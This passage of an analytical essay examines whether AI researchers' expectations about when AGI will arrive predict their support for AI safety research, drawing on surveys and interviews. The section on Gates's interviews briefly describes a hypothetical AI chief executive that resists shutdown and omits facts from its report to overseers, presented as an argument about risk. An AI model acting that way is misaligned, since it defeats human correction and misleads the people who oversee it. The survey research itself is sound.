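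Respondents in 2022 rated Russell's problem as more important, more difficult and more valuable to work on today than respondents in 2016 did. The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between the two surveys, so shorter timelines are again unlikely to be the reason. Respondents could have come to expect AGI to resemble current systems more closely, which would make today's work more relevant, but the surveys did not ask about that.

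Answers to a question about concern are similarly ambiguous. Grace and colleagues listed 11 scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, came first, with 86% choosing substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI whose goals people had set wrongly ranked seventh by the share choosing extreme concern. A low rating for that scenario might come from someone who expects HLMI in 2080, beyond the thirty-year limit, or from someone who expects it in 2035 but thinks the danger is small.

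### Supporters who are not alarmed

Many researchers share Christiano's combination of hope for the future and support for AI safety work. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, and 70% wanted safety research to have higher priority. If everyone had answered both questions, at least 38% would have to hold both views. Not everyone did, but AI Impacts assigned the safety question at random, so the overlap among researchers like those in the sample should be at least about that large.

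AI Impacts asked researchers to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research. In 2023, 11% answered "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent". The total, 55%, was down from 59% the year before. Combined with the share who want more safety research, this implies that at least a quarter of researchers would give one of these answers and also want more safety research.

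This makes the question a poor measure of hostility to safety work. It is also a poor measure of how distance to AGI affects researchers' views, because a researcher who thinks that worried people misunderstand the field may mean that they expect AGI too soon, that they imagine machines with human motives, or that they confuse a chatbot's fluency with understanding. Grace and colleagues thought the answers might reflect a belief that the general public misunderstands AI, in which case they are weak evidence of what researchers think of their colleagues' arguments.

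Researchers can support safety research without wanting to slow AI down. When asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% of respondents chose slower than the current speed and 39% chose faster. Both groups include people who support safety research, so any single belief, including one about the distance to AGI, is less likely to predict answers to the broad safety question well.

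### Pairing each respondent's answers

A direct test of the hypothesis would compare each respondent's timeline with that respondent's view of safety research. Grace and colleagues do not report this comparison in their paper or its appendices. They do relate HLMI dates to region, time in the field and number of citations, and views of the outcome to how much thought respondents had given the subject.

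Their results on how much respondents had thought about smarter-than-human machines also need careful reading. In one table, 71% of those who had thought most about the subject gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought least. In another, the median answer among people who had thought more was 5%. If both tables describe the same group, they can't both be right, because a median of 5% means that at least half the group answered 5% or less.

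Grace and colleagues have published their anonymized data, so other researchers can test whether respondents' timelines are related to their support for safety research. In 2023, 1,714 respondents gave usable forecasts for high-level machine intelligence and 1,329 answered the safety question. If AI Impacts assigned the two questions independently, about 820 people answered both. An analyst could divide them into two halves by forecast date and compare the share in each half who want more safety research. A sample of that size would probably be large enough to detect a gap of ten percentage points. Even a clear gap would show only that timelines predict support, not that they cause it.

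The 2019 survey is harder to use. Zhang and colleagues collected both forecasts and opinions about safety, but their paper on governance omits the forecasts, and they could not release the full data because they had promised respondents privacy. They did find that researchers who knew more about AI safety, or wanted it to have higher priority, were more likely to support *pre-publication review*, in which an institution discusses the ethical implications of a paper before it appears. This gives some reason to think that answers to the safety question reflect a stable attitude, and that a link with timelines could be found if one exists.

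### How wording moves the date

A test of this kind would also need a good measure of each person's timeline, and the dates people give in surveys are a poor one. AI Impacts randomly gives each respondent one of two versions of its timing questions. In the *fixed-probabilities* version, respondents say how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the *fixed-years* version, they say how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. The answers to both versions are points on the same curve, so the two should give about the same result.

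In the 2023 survey, the fixed-probabilities version of the questionnaire gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 17 years, and the fixed-years version gave a 50% chance within 34 years. If an analyst counted anything under 25 years as "near", the average respondent's forecast would be near or far depending on which version she received.

The choice of milestone matters even more. In 2023 respondents put HLMI 24 years away but full automation of labour 93 years away, although a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job too. In the 2024 wave the gap was still 56 years. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. They noted that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents also had to consider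 four particular jobs and name one they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have reminded them how many difficult jobs there are.

Comparing only people who answered the same version solves part of this problem. If the fixed-years version doubled everyone's answer, the order of the respondents would stay the same and the link with safety views would remain. But such large effects suggest, as Kaufman had suspected, that many respondents had no settled date in mind and worked one out on the spot. The median respondent finished the whole survey in about 16 minutes, and 206 people gave at least one set of probabilities that fell as more years passed, which is impossible.

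Noise of this kind weakens correlations. The standard correction in statistics uses the *reliability* of each measure, the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between people:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of timeline answers × reliability of safety answers).

If the true correlation were 0.45, as in the invented table of 100 researchers, and the reliabilities were 0.5 for timelines and 0.7 for safety views, the survey would show a correlation of about 0.27. These reliabilities are also invented, since AI Impacts did not ask respondents the same question twice. In the survey data, timelines would account for about 7% of the variation in safety views instead of 20%. A weak link could therefore mean that distance to AGI matters little, or that the surveys measure it badly.

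Respondents' estimates of risk varied less with wording. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer in 2023 was 5% for three questions about extinction or similarly bad outcomes and 10% for a fourth. The answers may be similar partly out of habit, since 5% is a natural choice for anyone who wants to say "unlikely but possible". Grace and colleagues cite another study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold depending on how the question was asked.

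### Technical distance

The dates discussed so far measure time rather than technical distance. AI Impacts came closest to measuring technical distance when it asked respondents how far their own area had progressed towards human-level performance since they began working in it. Grace and colleagues extrapolated from each answer at a constant rate, and the median area reached human level in 19 years. This turns a judgement about remaining work back into years. The question also covers only one area at a time, and a specialist in speech recognition can think her problem is nearly solved without believing AGI is close.

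Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll by the publication Cybernews of 103 people who had published or contributed to research on AI. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% thought it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Yet 52% thought that reaching AGI would require a fundamental discovery, while 19% thought current methods were enough and 26% thought they might be.

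About 66% of these researchers therefore put AGI no more than five years away, and 52% thought it needed a fundamental discovery, so at least 18% gave both answers. Unless some of them contradicted themselves by saying that AGI already exists and that nobody can yet build it, at least 18% expected the discovery within five years. Classifying researchers only by the date they gave would put these people among those who think AGI is near, although they share Littman's reason for doubting that today's safety work will transfer.

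## Vael Gates's 97 interviews of 2022

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, asked 97 AI researchers when AGI would arrive and what they thought of two arguments that it would be dangerous. Gates also asked many of them whether they would work on the problem, and reported how each person's views on timelines and safety research were related. AI Impacts asked a much larger group about both subjects but did not report how each person's answers were related.

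### How Gates ran the interviews

According to *Interviews*, the project's main page, Gates chose 92 of the researchers at random from people who submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. Other people recommended the remaining five. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022), Gates described these five as generally more senior and as people whose opinions about safety would be particularly useful to hear. They had thought about alignment much more than the other 92.

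The invitation offered payment and described a study of how AI researchers see AI and the future of the field. It did not mention safety, so people who disliked the subject had no special reason to refuse. Gates recalled that the response rate among the conference authors was usually under 5%, and thought this had favoured "friendly, sociable people" who had time and wanted to help, to talk about their work or to earn the money. The 97 interviewees were mostly young, with an average age of about 31, and 38 were doctoral students.

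Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes and was more like a debate than a questionnaire. Gates presented an argument, listened to the objections and often answered them. One argument, a version of Russell's, was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive told to maximize profit without exploiting anybody, an instruction that is hard to express as a mathematical objective.

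The other argument concerned *instrumental incentives*, which are reasons to do something because it helps with almost any goal. An AI chief executive can't carry out its plans if people shut it down, so it has a reason to prevent that even if nobody made survival one of its goals. If it has to get human approval through a one-page memo, it might leave out the facts that would make people refuse.

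Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang then did most of the tagging of recurring answers in the transcripts, and Maheen Shermohammed analysed the tags, according to the *“AI Risk Discussions” website*. The project has released 83 of the transcripts, which also supplied material for a later survey. Michael Littman, one of the sceptics Kaufman interviewed in 2017, let Gates publish his transcript with his name attached.

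### When AGI would come

Gates first described very general systems, perhaps able to replace all current human jobs, and reminded interviewees how far AI had come since 2012. Gates suggested that more money, talent and computing power might eventually produce such systems, or that the field might hit a limit and need a new paradigm. Gates then asked whether, "regardless of how we get there", they thought this would ever happen, "and if so when?" The question therefore measured timelines rather than technical distance.

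73 of the 97 interviewees said at some point in the conversation that AGI would happen. The table gives their estimates in two ways because several people gave more than one. The last column counts each person once, under "very wide range" if they ever gave such a range and otherwise under their soonest estimate.

| When AGI will arrive | Share of the 73 who gave this answer at any point | Researchers, each counted once |
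|---|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 32% | 19 |
| In 50 to 200 years | 40% | 24 |
| In more than 200 years | 18% | 9 |
| Very wide range | 28% | 20 |
| Never | – | 21 |
| No usable answer | – | 4 |

These estimates look much later than the HLMI dates in AI Impacts' survey of the same year, perhaps largely because Gates asked about replacing all jobs. Gates's question is closer to the survey's question about full automation of labour, which respondents expected around 2164. That date would fall in the largest group in the table.

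Thirty people said at some point that AGI would never happen. Gates had tried to set aside the question of how AGI would be reached, but many of them rejected it because they couldn't see how current progress in AI would lead there. This was their most common reason. In a talk at Stanford that June, Gates (2022) listed others: human biology or creativity is special, intelligence needs a body, people would first have to understand the brain, or the field would need a paradigm shift.

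Not seeing how present methods would produce AGI is an odd reason for saying "never", because AGI could still be possible but take a long time or need a new idea. Some of the 30 seem to have accepted this during the interview, since nine of them also gave a date. Gates checked four of the nine cases and found that "never" had come first. These people may have thought about the question properly for the first time, or they may have given way because Gates kept arguing. Gates liked to point out, for example, that evolution had already produced human intelligence.

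### Expecting AGI and accepting the arguments

In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) concluded that believing AGI will happen is "approximately a prerequisite" for being concerned about AI risk. The evidence was that people who expected AGI were more likely to call the alignment argument (correlation 0.28) and the instrumental incentives argument (0.27) valid.

Gates and Shermohammed did not publish the counts behind these correlations in a table, but only one set of whole numbers fits both the correlations and the published totals:

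| | Accepted the alignment argument | Accepted the instrumental-incentives argument |
|---|---|---|
| Said AGI will happen | 46 of 72 (64%) | 49 of 72 (68%) |
| Said only that it never will | 6 of 20 (30%) | 6 of 17 (35%) |

"Prerequisite" is too strong, even with "approximately" before it, because about a third of the people who thought AGI would never happen still accepted each argument. Their views were consistent, since both arguments are about what highly intelligent systems would do, and a person can accept them while believing that nobody will build such systems. Worrying about the danger would be stranger, but Gates measured whether people agreed with the arguments, not whether they worried.

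Shermohammed also noticed that the link looked lopsided. Nearly everybody who accepted the alignment argument expected AGI (46 of 52, or 88%), but many who expected AGI rejected the argument. Most of this lopsidedness arises because more interviewees expected AGI than accepted the argument. If the two beliefs had been unrelated, 78% of those who accepted the argument would still have expected AGI, and 57% of those who expected AGI would have accepted the argument. The actual figures, 88% and 64%, are about 10 and 7 points higher.

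The correlations also compare people who expected AGI at *any* time with people who never expected it. Among those who did expect it, an earlier date did not reliably go with agreement. People who expected AGI within 50 years, or in more than 200, accepted the alignment argument more often than people who expected it in 50 to 200 years. But the 50-to-200-year group was among the most likely to accept the argument about instrumental incentives. The groups were small, so the safest reading is that agreement depended somewhat on whether people expected AGI and hardly at all on when. This is not surprising, because a timeline has no obvious bearing on whether an argument about intelligent machines is valid.

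### Timelines and willingness to do the work

Willingness to work on alignment followed timelines more closely. Gates asked about it in several ways, but the core question was whether the researcher would work on AI alignment research. Three people were already doing so and 13 were potentially interested. Another 35 said no, and the remaining 46 had no usable answer. (Gates got some kind of reply from 55 people, but four of the replies fitted none of these categories.)

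| | Already working on it | Potentially interested | No | No usable answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said AGI will happen | 3 | 13 | 29 | 28 | 73 |
| Said only that it never will | 0 | 0 | 5 | 16 | 21 |
| No answer about AGI | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

All 16 people who were interested in alignment research or already working on it expected AGI to happen. Among those who expected AGI, interest fell as the timeline lengthened, a pattern Gates also noted. People who put AGI more than 200 years away were about as uninterested as people who thought it would never come. Those who gave a very wide range fell in between, and five of the 13 who answered were interested or already working.

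Kaufman's hypothesis predicts this pattern, which here appears in individual researchers' answers and not only in averages.

The three people already doing alignment research all gave timelines of 50 years or less and accepted both arguments. If three timelines were drawn at random from the 73 people who expected AGI, the chance of all three being that short would be about 3%. But Gates noticed the similarity only after looking at the results, and a group of three will often have something in common. Their work may also have shortened their timelines, rather than short timelines leading them to the work.

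### The people Gates did not ask

Gates tended not to ask about alignment work when a researcher thought AGI would never happen or had rejected the arguments, because the question would have been frustrating. The people most relevant to the hypothesis are therefore largely missing from the answers. Gates got a usable answer from 45 of the 73 people who expected AGI (62%), but from only five of the 21 who didn't (24%).

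If everybody without an answer is counted as uninterested, 22% of those who expected AGI were interested in safety work or already doing it, compared with none of those who didn't expect AGI. If expecting AGI made no difference, the chance that all 16 interested or working researchers would come from the first group would be only about 1%. This looks like stronger evidence than it is, because the count treats 16 AGI sceptics as uninterested when most of them were never asked about safety work.

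To correct for this, we can count only the people who answered, which gives 16 of 45 (36%) and none of five. The gap in percentages is wider, but the evidence for it is much weaker. If expecting AGI made no difference, five people drawn at random from these 50 would all be uninterested about 13% of the time.

Leaving out the people with no answer doesn't make the two groups comparable either, because Gates decided whom to ask partly by how interested they seemed. The five sceptics who were asked may therefore have been more receptive than the other 16. Since all five still said no, the sceptics as a whole might have been even less interested than the same result from a random five would suggest. Gates probably also favoured receptive people among those who expected AGI, which would make 36% too high. The first bias would hide part of a real link and the second would exaggerate it, and the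 answers don't show which is larger.

The choice of whom to count can matter a lot, as the results for the alignment argument show. Among all participants, 12 of the 55 who accepted the argument (22%) were interested in working on AI safety or already doing so, compared with 4 of the 40 who did not accept it (10%). Among only those who answered the question about work, the difference nearly disappears, with 12 of 37 (32%) and 4 of 13 (31%). Gates thought the link would probably have been a little stronger if everyone had been asked, because more people who rejected the argument would have said no.

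The link with timelines holds up better than this because it appears in both calculations. The decline in interest among people who expected AGI is also less vulnerable to the problem, because Gates's rule was to skip people who said "never", not people who said "in 300 years". But people who said "in 300 years" may also have seemed not worth asking, and 16 interested or active researchers are too few to compare across four groups with much confidence.

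### Tagging, chance and third factors

Huang and Gates had to turn long conversations into yes-or-no answers, and people often gave more than one answer. Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 did both. The analysis counts everyone who did both as accepting the argument.

The taggers could also see the whole conversation. A tagger may read "I might look into that" as interest in alignment work if the researcher expects AGI in 20 years and finds the arguments persuasive, but as politeness if the researcher thinks AGI will never arrive. This would create a correlation even if the researchers' own views were unrelated. Gates did not check all the tags, and no second person tagged the transcripts independently, so there is no measure of the effect's size. Random tagging errors would instead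 have weakened the correlations.

Some of the correlations may also be due to chance, because Shermohammed tested many pairs of answers. The nine main variables, which include expecting AGI, accepting each argument and being willing to work on alignment, make 36 pairs. If none of them were related, one or two pairs would still be expected to pass the usual 5% test, but six did. A strict correction for 36 tests lowers the threshold to about 0.14%, and only two pairs pass it. One pair is having heard of AI safety and having heard of alignment, which were almost certain to be related because alignment is part of AI safety. The other is changing one's mind during the interview and reporting a lasting effect months later.

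A link this strong between expecting AGI and accepting the alignment argument would arise by chance about 0.6% of the time, so it fails the strict test. That test may be too harsh, because someone who opened the data only to test Kaufman's hypothesis would have looked at one or two pairs, and 0.6% would then be fairly convincing. The link between expecting AGI and being willing to work on alignment fails even the uncorrected test.

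Some of the correlation may also come from where people worked, because academics at higher-ranked universities were more likely both to expect AGI and to accept the arguments. But in a rough calculation, holding university rank constant reduced the correlation between expecting AGI and accepting the alignment argument only slightly, from 0.28 to about 0.22.

Familiarity with AI safety may matter more than timelines for willingness to work on it. Among people who answered the question about alignment work, 37% of those who had heard of AI safety were interested or already working on it, compared with 10% of those who hadn't. The analysis does not separate the effect of familiarity from that of timelines, and people who follow discussions of AI safety will also have met arguments that AGI is near.

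The five recommended experts can't account for much of this link, although Gates chose them for their opinions on safety and they could have produced a link by themselves. Gates left them out of a later follow-up. Of the 16 people who were interested in safety work or already doing it, 13 answered that follow-up, so at least those 13 must have been conference authors.

### Why researchers declined

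People mostly gave personal or work-related reasons for not wanting to do alignment research. They had other priorities, interests and skills, or a job that didn't leave room for it. Some felt they were not at the forefront of research and would not be a good fit. Others wanted to see the problem in current systems first, much as Kaufman's sceptics had wanted a convincing example of the catastrophe.

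Distance to AGI is not among the main reasons, but this is weak evidence that it didn't matter, because Gates tended not to ask the people most likely to answer "because AGI is centuries away". The answers do show that expecting AGI was far from sufficient, since 29 of the 45 people who expected it and gave a usable answer declined.

Even among the 13 who were potentially interested, nearly all attached conditions. They needed to learn more, or wanted a specific research question or some incentive. In the Stanford talk, Gates reported that several people found the field too unformed and wanted help working out its questions. One had tried long-term safety work and found it depressing without a community doing it.

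Gates came to doubt that the question measured sympathy with the arguments at all. Researchers may have thought Gates was asking whether they were free to take on a project that was close to their current research and fit their own idea of alignment, which for some meant ethics. Several said yes because they were already working on the reliability or fairness of current systems. The analysis counts them as "no" unless they also showed interest in research on advanced AI.

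On this account, two researchers who expect AGI at the same time could disagree about whether AI safety is worth working on because one studies how systems learn from rewards and the other studies image recognition. Gates concluded that anyone recruiting researchers should bring them concrete technical problems related to their current work, because general philosophical arguments would not be enough.

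Elsewhere in the conversations, seven people raised an objection based on technical distance, saying they would need to know what type of AGI people were building before they could make it safe. Littman and Wiedenbeck had told Kaufman something similar. More people raised objections that would apply at any distance. Seventeen thought misuse of AI was a bigger problem, and 11 thought AGI was less dangerous than other large threats. Russia invaded Ukraine during the weeks of the interviews, and Gates thought this had influenced the comparison with other threats. Gates did not put these points to everyone, so the numbers show only how often they came up.

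Gates had some sympathy with the claim that nobody can predict how future systems will fail until those systems are closer. Gates said that people who worried about AI in the 1950s could hardly have made much progress on alignment because they didn't know about deep learning. If AGI were 300 years and several paradigm shifts away, Gates thought it would probably be right to wait before getting really worried, but supported starting now because AGI might come in 10, 20 or perhaps 40 years. The distance to AGI was therefore close to decisive for the interviewer's view of when to worry, but not for whether the arguments were valid.

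### Five months later

At the end of July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the participants, leaving out the 11 whose transcripts had already been published. Among other questions, Gates asked whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had caused them to take any new action in their work. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect and 12 (15%) a new action.

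Gates judged that a researcher's AGI timeline did not help predict whether they reported a lasting effect or new actions after the interview. People who put AGI more than 200 years away reported fewer of both, but some who had said it would never happen reported new actions. Only 12 people reported any action, so the follow-up could have missed a moderate link with timelines. A lasting effect does not necessarily mean that someone became more worried. People who had not accepted the alignment argument in the interview were more likely to report a lasting effect than people who had.

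None of the 12 people who took new action had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview; they had either said no or had no usable answer. Seven of the 28 people who had said no and later replied reported a new action, compared with none of the 11 potentially interested people who replied. The groups are small, so this difference could be luck. If seven of these 39 people were chosen at random, there would be about an 8% chance that none came from the interested group.

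The result still casts doubt on what the link between shorter timelines and saying "I might" measured. Gates asked only about "new actions", so the 12 may have done things that had little to do with alignment, such as choosing a project differently or mentioning the subject to a colleague. But none of the 11 who had said they might work on the problem reported doing anything new within five months, and some of them should have if potential interest had been a good sign that someone would start.

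## Studies of why experts disagree, 2023 to 2025

Gates did not ask every interviewee about alignment work. Field used Gates's interviews to build a questionnaire that put the same questions to every respondent, and published the results in 2025.

### Nine statements

Field transcribed 42 of the interviews, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and replies, and rewrote the top nine as short statements. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

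The statements are grouped along the lines of Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which sorts about 35 objections to concern about AI into six classes. Two of the objections are about distance to AGI: "Too Far" is about time, and "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI" is about technical distance. Yampolskiy put both under priorities, but put "AI Safety Can't be Done Today" in another class, with doubts about particular safety methods. Littman had combined two of these objections when he told Kaufman that AGI was too many breakthroughs away for productive safety work, but a person could hold either one alone.

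Yampolskiy listed arguments but did not count how many people hold them. He also takes a side in the dispute, since he compares sceptics with people who deny climate change. His replies to the "Too Far" objection repeat those that Russell and others had made years before.

None of the nine statements in Field's survey matches "AI Safety Can't be Done Today", the objection that Ng, Littman and Wiedenbeck all made. The nearest is "Safety work often slows progress and wastes time", which only 17% of respondents agreed with.

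### Who answered

Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 responded. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, and about 100 were doctoral students. Most of the safety researchers who took part came from ERA:AI, the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the study. They may share short timelines and an interest in safety because they belong to the same community.

Field used a definition of AGI from Rob Bensinger of MIRI that requires the AI to outdo the best human scientists. A respondent could expect AI to take over most office work by 2030 and still think AGI in this sense was far away.

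Field's consent form mentioned AI safety, whereas Gates and AI Impacts left it out of their invitations, so people with no patience for the subject could have stopped there. Self-selection can change results greatly. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median member of a Harvard audience put the chance of AI causing human extinction or severe disempowerment at 40–60%, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues. Field's respondents were not such an alarmed group, since 43% of them thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI.

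The table gives average agreement on the five-point scale for the two statements about distance and one about concern.

| Statement | Agree, all respondents | Mean, all | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 2.98 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 2.54 | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
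| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.92 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

On both statements, safety researchers thought AGI was closer than the other groups did, and they were also the most concerned. The other two groups fit the hypothesis less well, because people in industry were slightly less inclined than academics to call AGI too far away but were also slightly less concerned.

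The groups are smaller than Field's headline figures suggest. In a chart of when people want AGI built, Field gives the number of safety researchers as 10, but ten people can't be split into the 25% and 75% shown. The group's mean of 1.86 is possible with seven people (13 divided by 7) but not with eight or ten. All the published means fit a total of 83 respondents: 55 academics, 14 people in industry, 7 safety researchers and 7 others. The chart's percentages fit 86 people, including 8 safety researchers. These counts are inferences, but they fit the published figures closely. If there were seven safety researchers, one of them changing an answer from 1 to 5 would have raised the group's mean by more than half a point.

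### What went with "too far away"

Field also reports how agreement with "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" correlated with twelve other answers.

| Other answer | Correlation with "too far away" |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 0.33 |
| Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI | −0.31 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 0.30 |
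| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI | −0.29 |
| Familiarity with Markov random fields, a specialized machine-learning topic | 0.28 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | −0.24 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 0.23 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 0.22 |
| Familiarity with instrumental convergence | −0.14 |
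| Familiarity with the alignment problem | −0.09 |
| Wanting AGI built sooner | 0.09 |
| Some AIs may deserve moral concern | −0.01 |

Only the first eight of the twelve correlations are significant at the 5% level. If none of the pairs were related, on average fewer than one would be significant, so the pattern is unlikely to be chance. But the individual estimates are too imprecise to rank the first eight. With 83 people, a correlation of −0.24 has a 95% interval of about −0.43 to −0.03.

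The answers about wasted time and researchers' concern are the closest to Kaufman's subject. People who thought AGI was too far away to worry about were more likely to call safety work a waste of time and less likely to think researchers should be concerned. Both links are in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but they are modest. The answer about distance accounts for about 9% of the variation in the answer about wasted time and 6% in the answer about concern.

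Even these figures probably exaggerate the effect of distance, because the statement about distance also includes a judgment about whether to worry. Agreement with it was about as closely related to the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks (0.33) as to the belief that existing methods can produce AGI (−0.31), so it seems to have measured respondents' attitudes to risk about as much as their views on technical distance.

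Removing the differences between occupational groups, using the inferred group sizes, weakens the correlation with concern only from −0.24 to about −0.23. The safety researchers therefore do not explain it, although they lie at one extreme on both statements and a few such people can create a correlation in a small sample. Academics who disagreed with each other about whether AGI was too far away to worry about must also have tended to differ about concern.

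A better test would compare concern with responses to the statement about existing paradigms, which makes no judgment about risk, but Field does not report that correlation. If technical distance affected concern only by making AGI seem too far away to worry about, the correlation should be about 0.07 (−0.31 × −0.24), which is too small to distinguish from zero in a survey of 83 people.

Field thought that two views of AI, rather than beliefs about the distance to AGI, divided the respondents. In the first view, AI is a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can switch off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives of its own, and researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field used five statements to define these views, and neither of the statements about distance was among them.

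A person who expects AI to remain a tool has a reason to dismiss loss of control even if AGI is five years away. The correlations of 0.22 and 0.23 suggest that this objection is largely separate from "too far away". It may predict concern better than distance does, but Field doesn't report the correlations between the tool beliefs and concern. The two worldviews have the same problem as the statement about distance, because each already includes an opinion about how serious the risk is.

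Field reports a strong link between views of AI risk and "timelines", which here means when respondents thought people *should* build AGI: 23% wanted it as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never. Field did not ask when they expected it. Their preference had almost no relation to thinking that AGI was too far away to worry about (0.09), so it can't be used to estimate how far away they thought AGI was.

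### Agreeing with both statements

Some respondents agreed both that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people rated both statements, at least 19% agreed with both (42% + 77% − 100%). On the inferred total of 83 respondents, that is at least 16 people, or nearly half of the 35 who thought AGI was too far away to worry about.

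The real number is probably higher. If the correlation of −0.24 on the five-point scale also held for simple agreement, about 23 of the 35 (66%) would have agreed that researchers should be concerned, compared with about 41 of the other 48 (85%). Distance would then predict concern, but most people in both groups would still be concerned.

These answers may be consistent, because the statement about concern doesn't mention AGI and many people expect catastrophes that don't require it. One of Field's respondents thought neural networks could never produce AGI but worried about people using AI where it didn't belong, such as in direct control of a vehicle. Another was more worried about harms that build up slowly, including fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts picked the three kinds of AI risk that most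 concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at about 27%.

Field's demanding definition of AGI may also help explain why some respondents agreed with two statements that point in opposite directions. A respondent may think that AI will not outdo the best scientists for decades, but that much weaker systems could still get out of control. Others may have thought that the public has no need to worry, but that engineers should think about disasters as part of their job. Some people also tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire says, which would produce the same overlap.

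The survey counts people as concerned whether they are thinking of cyberattacks or expect weaker systems to get out of control. How many people gave each reason matters for Kaufman's hypothesis, because the first group may still believe that research on loss of control is useless when AGI is so distant, while the second would support that research despite thinking AGI is far away.

### Familiarity with safety concepts

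Field suggested that scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. A third of respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name, and 63% said the same of *instrumental convergence*, the idea behind Gates's argument about instrumental incentives.

Familiarity with safety concepts was associated with some beliefs about risk. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Among those who knew at least a fair amount about scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. These percentages are consistent with 3 people out of 20 and 26 out of 63.

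Part of that gap may reflect people's jobs. The seven safety researchers gave the statement about turning AIs off a mean rating of 1.29, so low that none of them can have agreed with it. If all seven were among the 20 people who knew about scalable oversight, 3 of the other 13 (23%) agreed. The gap with the less familiar group would then shrink from 26 points to 18, though one of the groups would have only 13 people.

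Familiarity with the concepts was a poor predictor of whether people thought researchers should be concerned. Its correlations with that statement ranged from −0.06 to 0.09 across concepts, compared with −0.24 for the statement about distance. Gates found that people who had heard of AI safety were more willing to work on it, which seems to conflict with this result. But Gates asked about doing the work and Field asked about being concerned, and people can share a concern without knowing that there is a research field they could join. People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. In Field's survey, 51% of respondents thought advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, though most of them could not have known much about instrumental convergence.

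Where familiarity with AI safety and beliefs about risk are correlated, either could influence the other. Yampolskiy lists "Ignorant of Literature" as a type of sceptic, which assumes that reading would change such a person's mind. But people who think the subject is a waste of time have little reason to read about it.

Field ran a small experiment to test whether reading a short passage would change respondents' views. After the first set of ratings, each person was randomly assigned a passage and then rated the nine statements again. One passage came from Russell's *Of myths and moonshine*, one from Bill Joy's older warning about technology, and one from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a vivid near-future scenario. An ordinary news article about AI served as the comparison. People became slightly more concerned, but no passage had a statistically significant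 effect.

Giving people the Aschenbrenner passage was close to an experiment on distance to AGI, since any reader it convinced would think AGI was nearer. If distance were a crux for many respondents, those readers should also have become more concerned. But only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage, and a few minutes with an extract is unlikely to shorten anyone's timeline by much. One reader complained that the argument extrapolated naively from a graph. A useful version would have to change people's timelines first, then check whether their views of safety research changed too.

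### Two groups who both expected powerful AI

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and had them try to persuade one another. In an earlier forecasting tournament, the eleven "sceptics" had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The organizers expected the eleven "concerned" participants to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

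Most of the participants were probably not machine-learning researchers. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. Superforecasters are generalists with outstanding records in predicting events over a year or two. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. The organizers began recruiting this group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

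*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two groups hardly differed on whether powerful AI would arrive this century. The paper defines powerful AI as AI that exceeds people's cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, which is close to AGI.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
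| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, start of project | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, end of project | 0.12% | 20% |
| Year when AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

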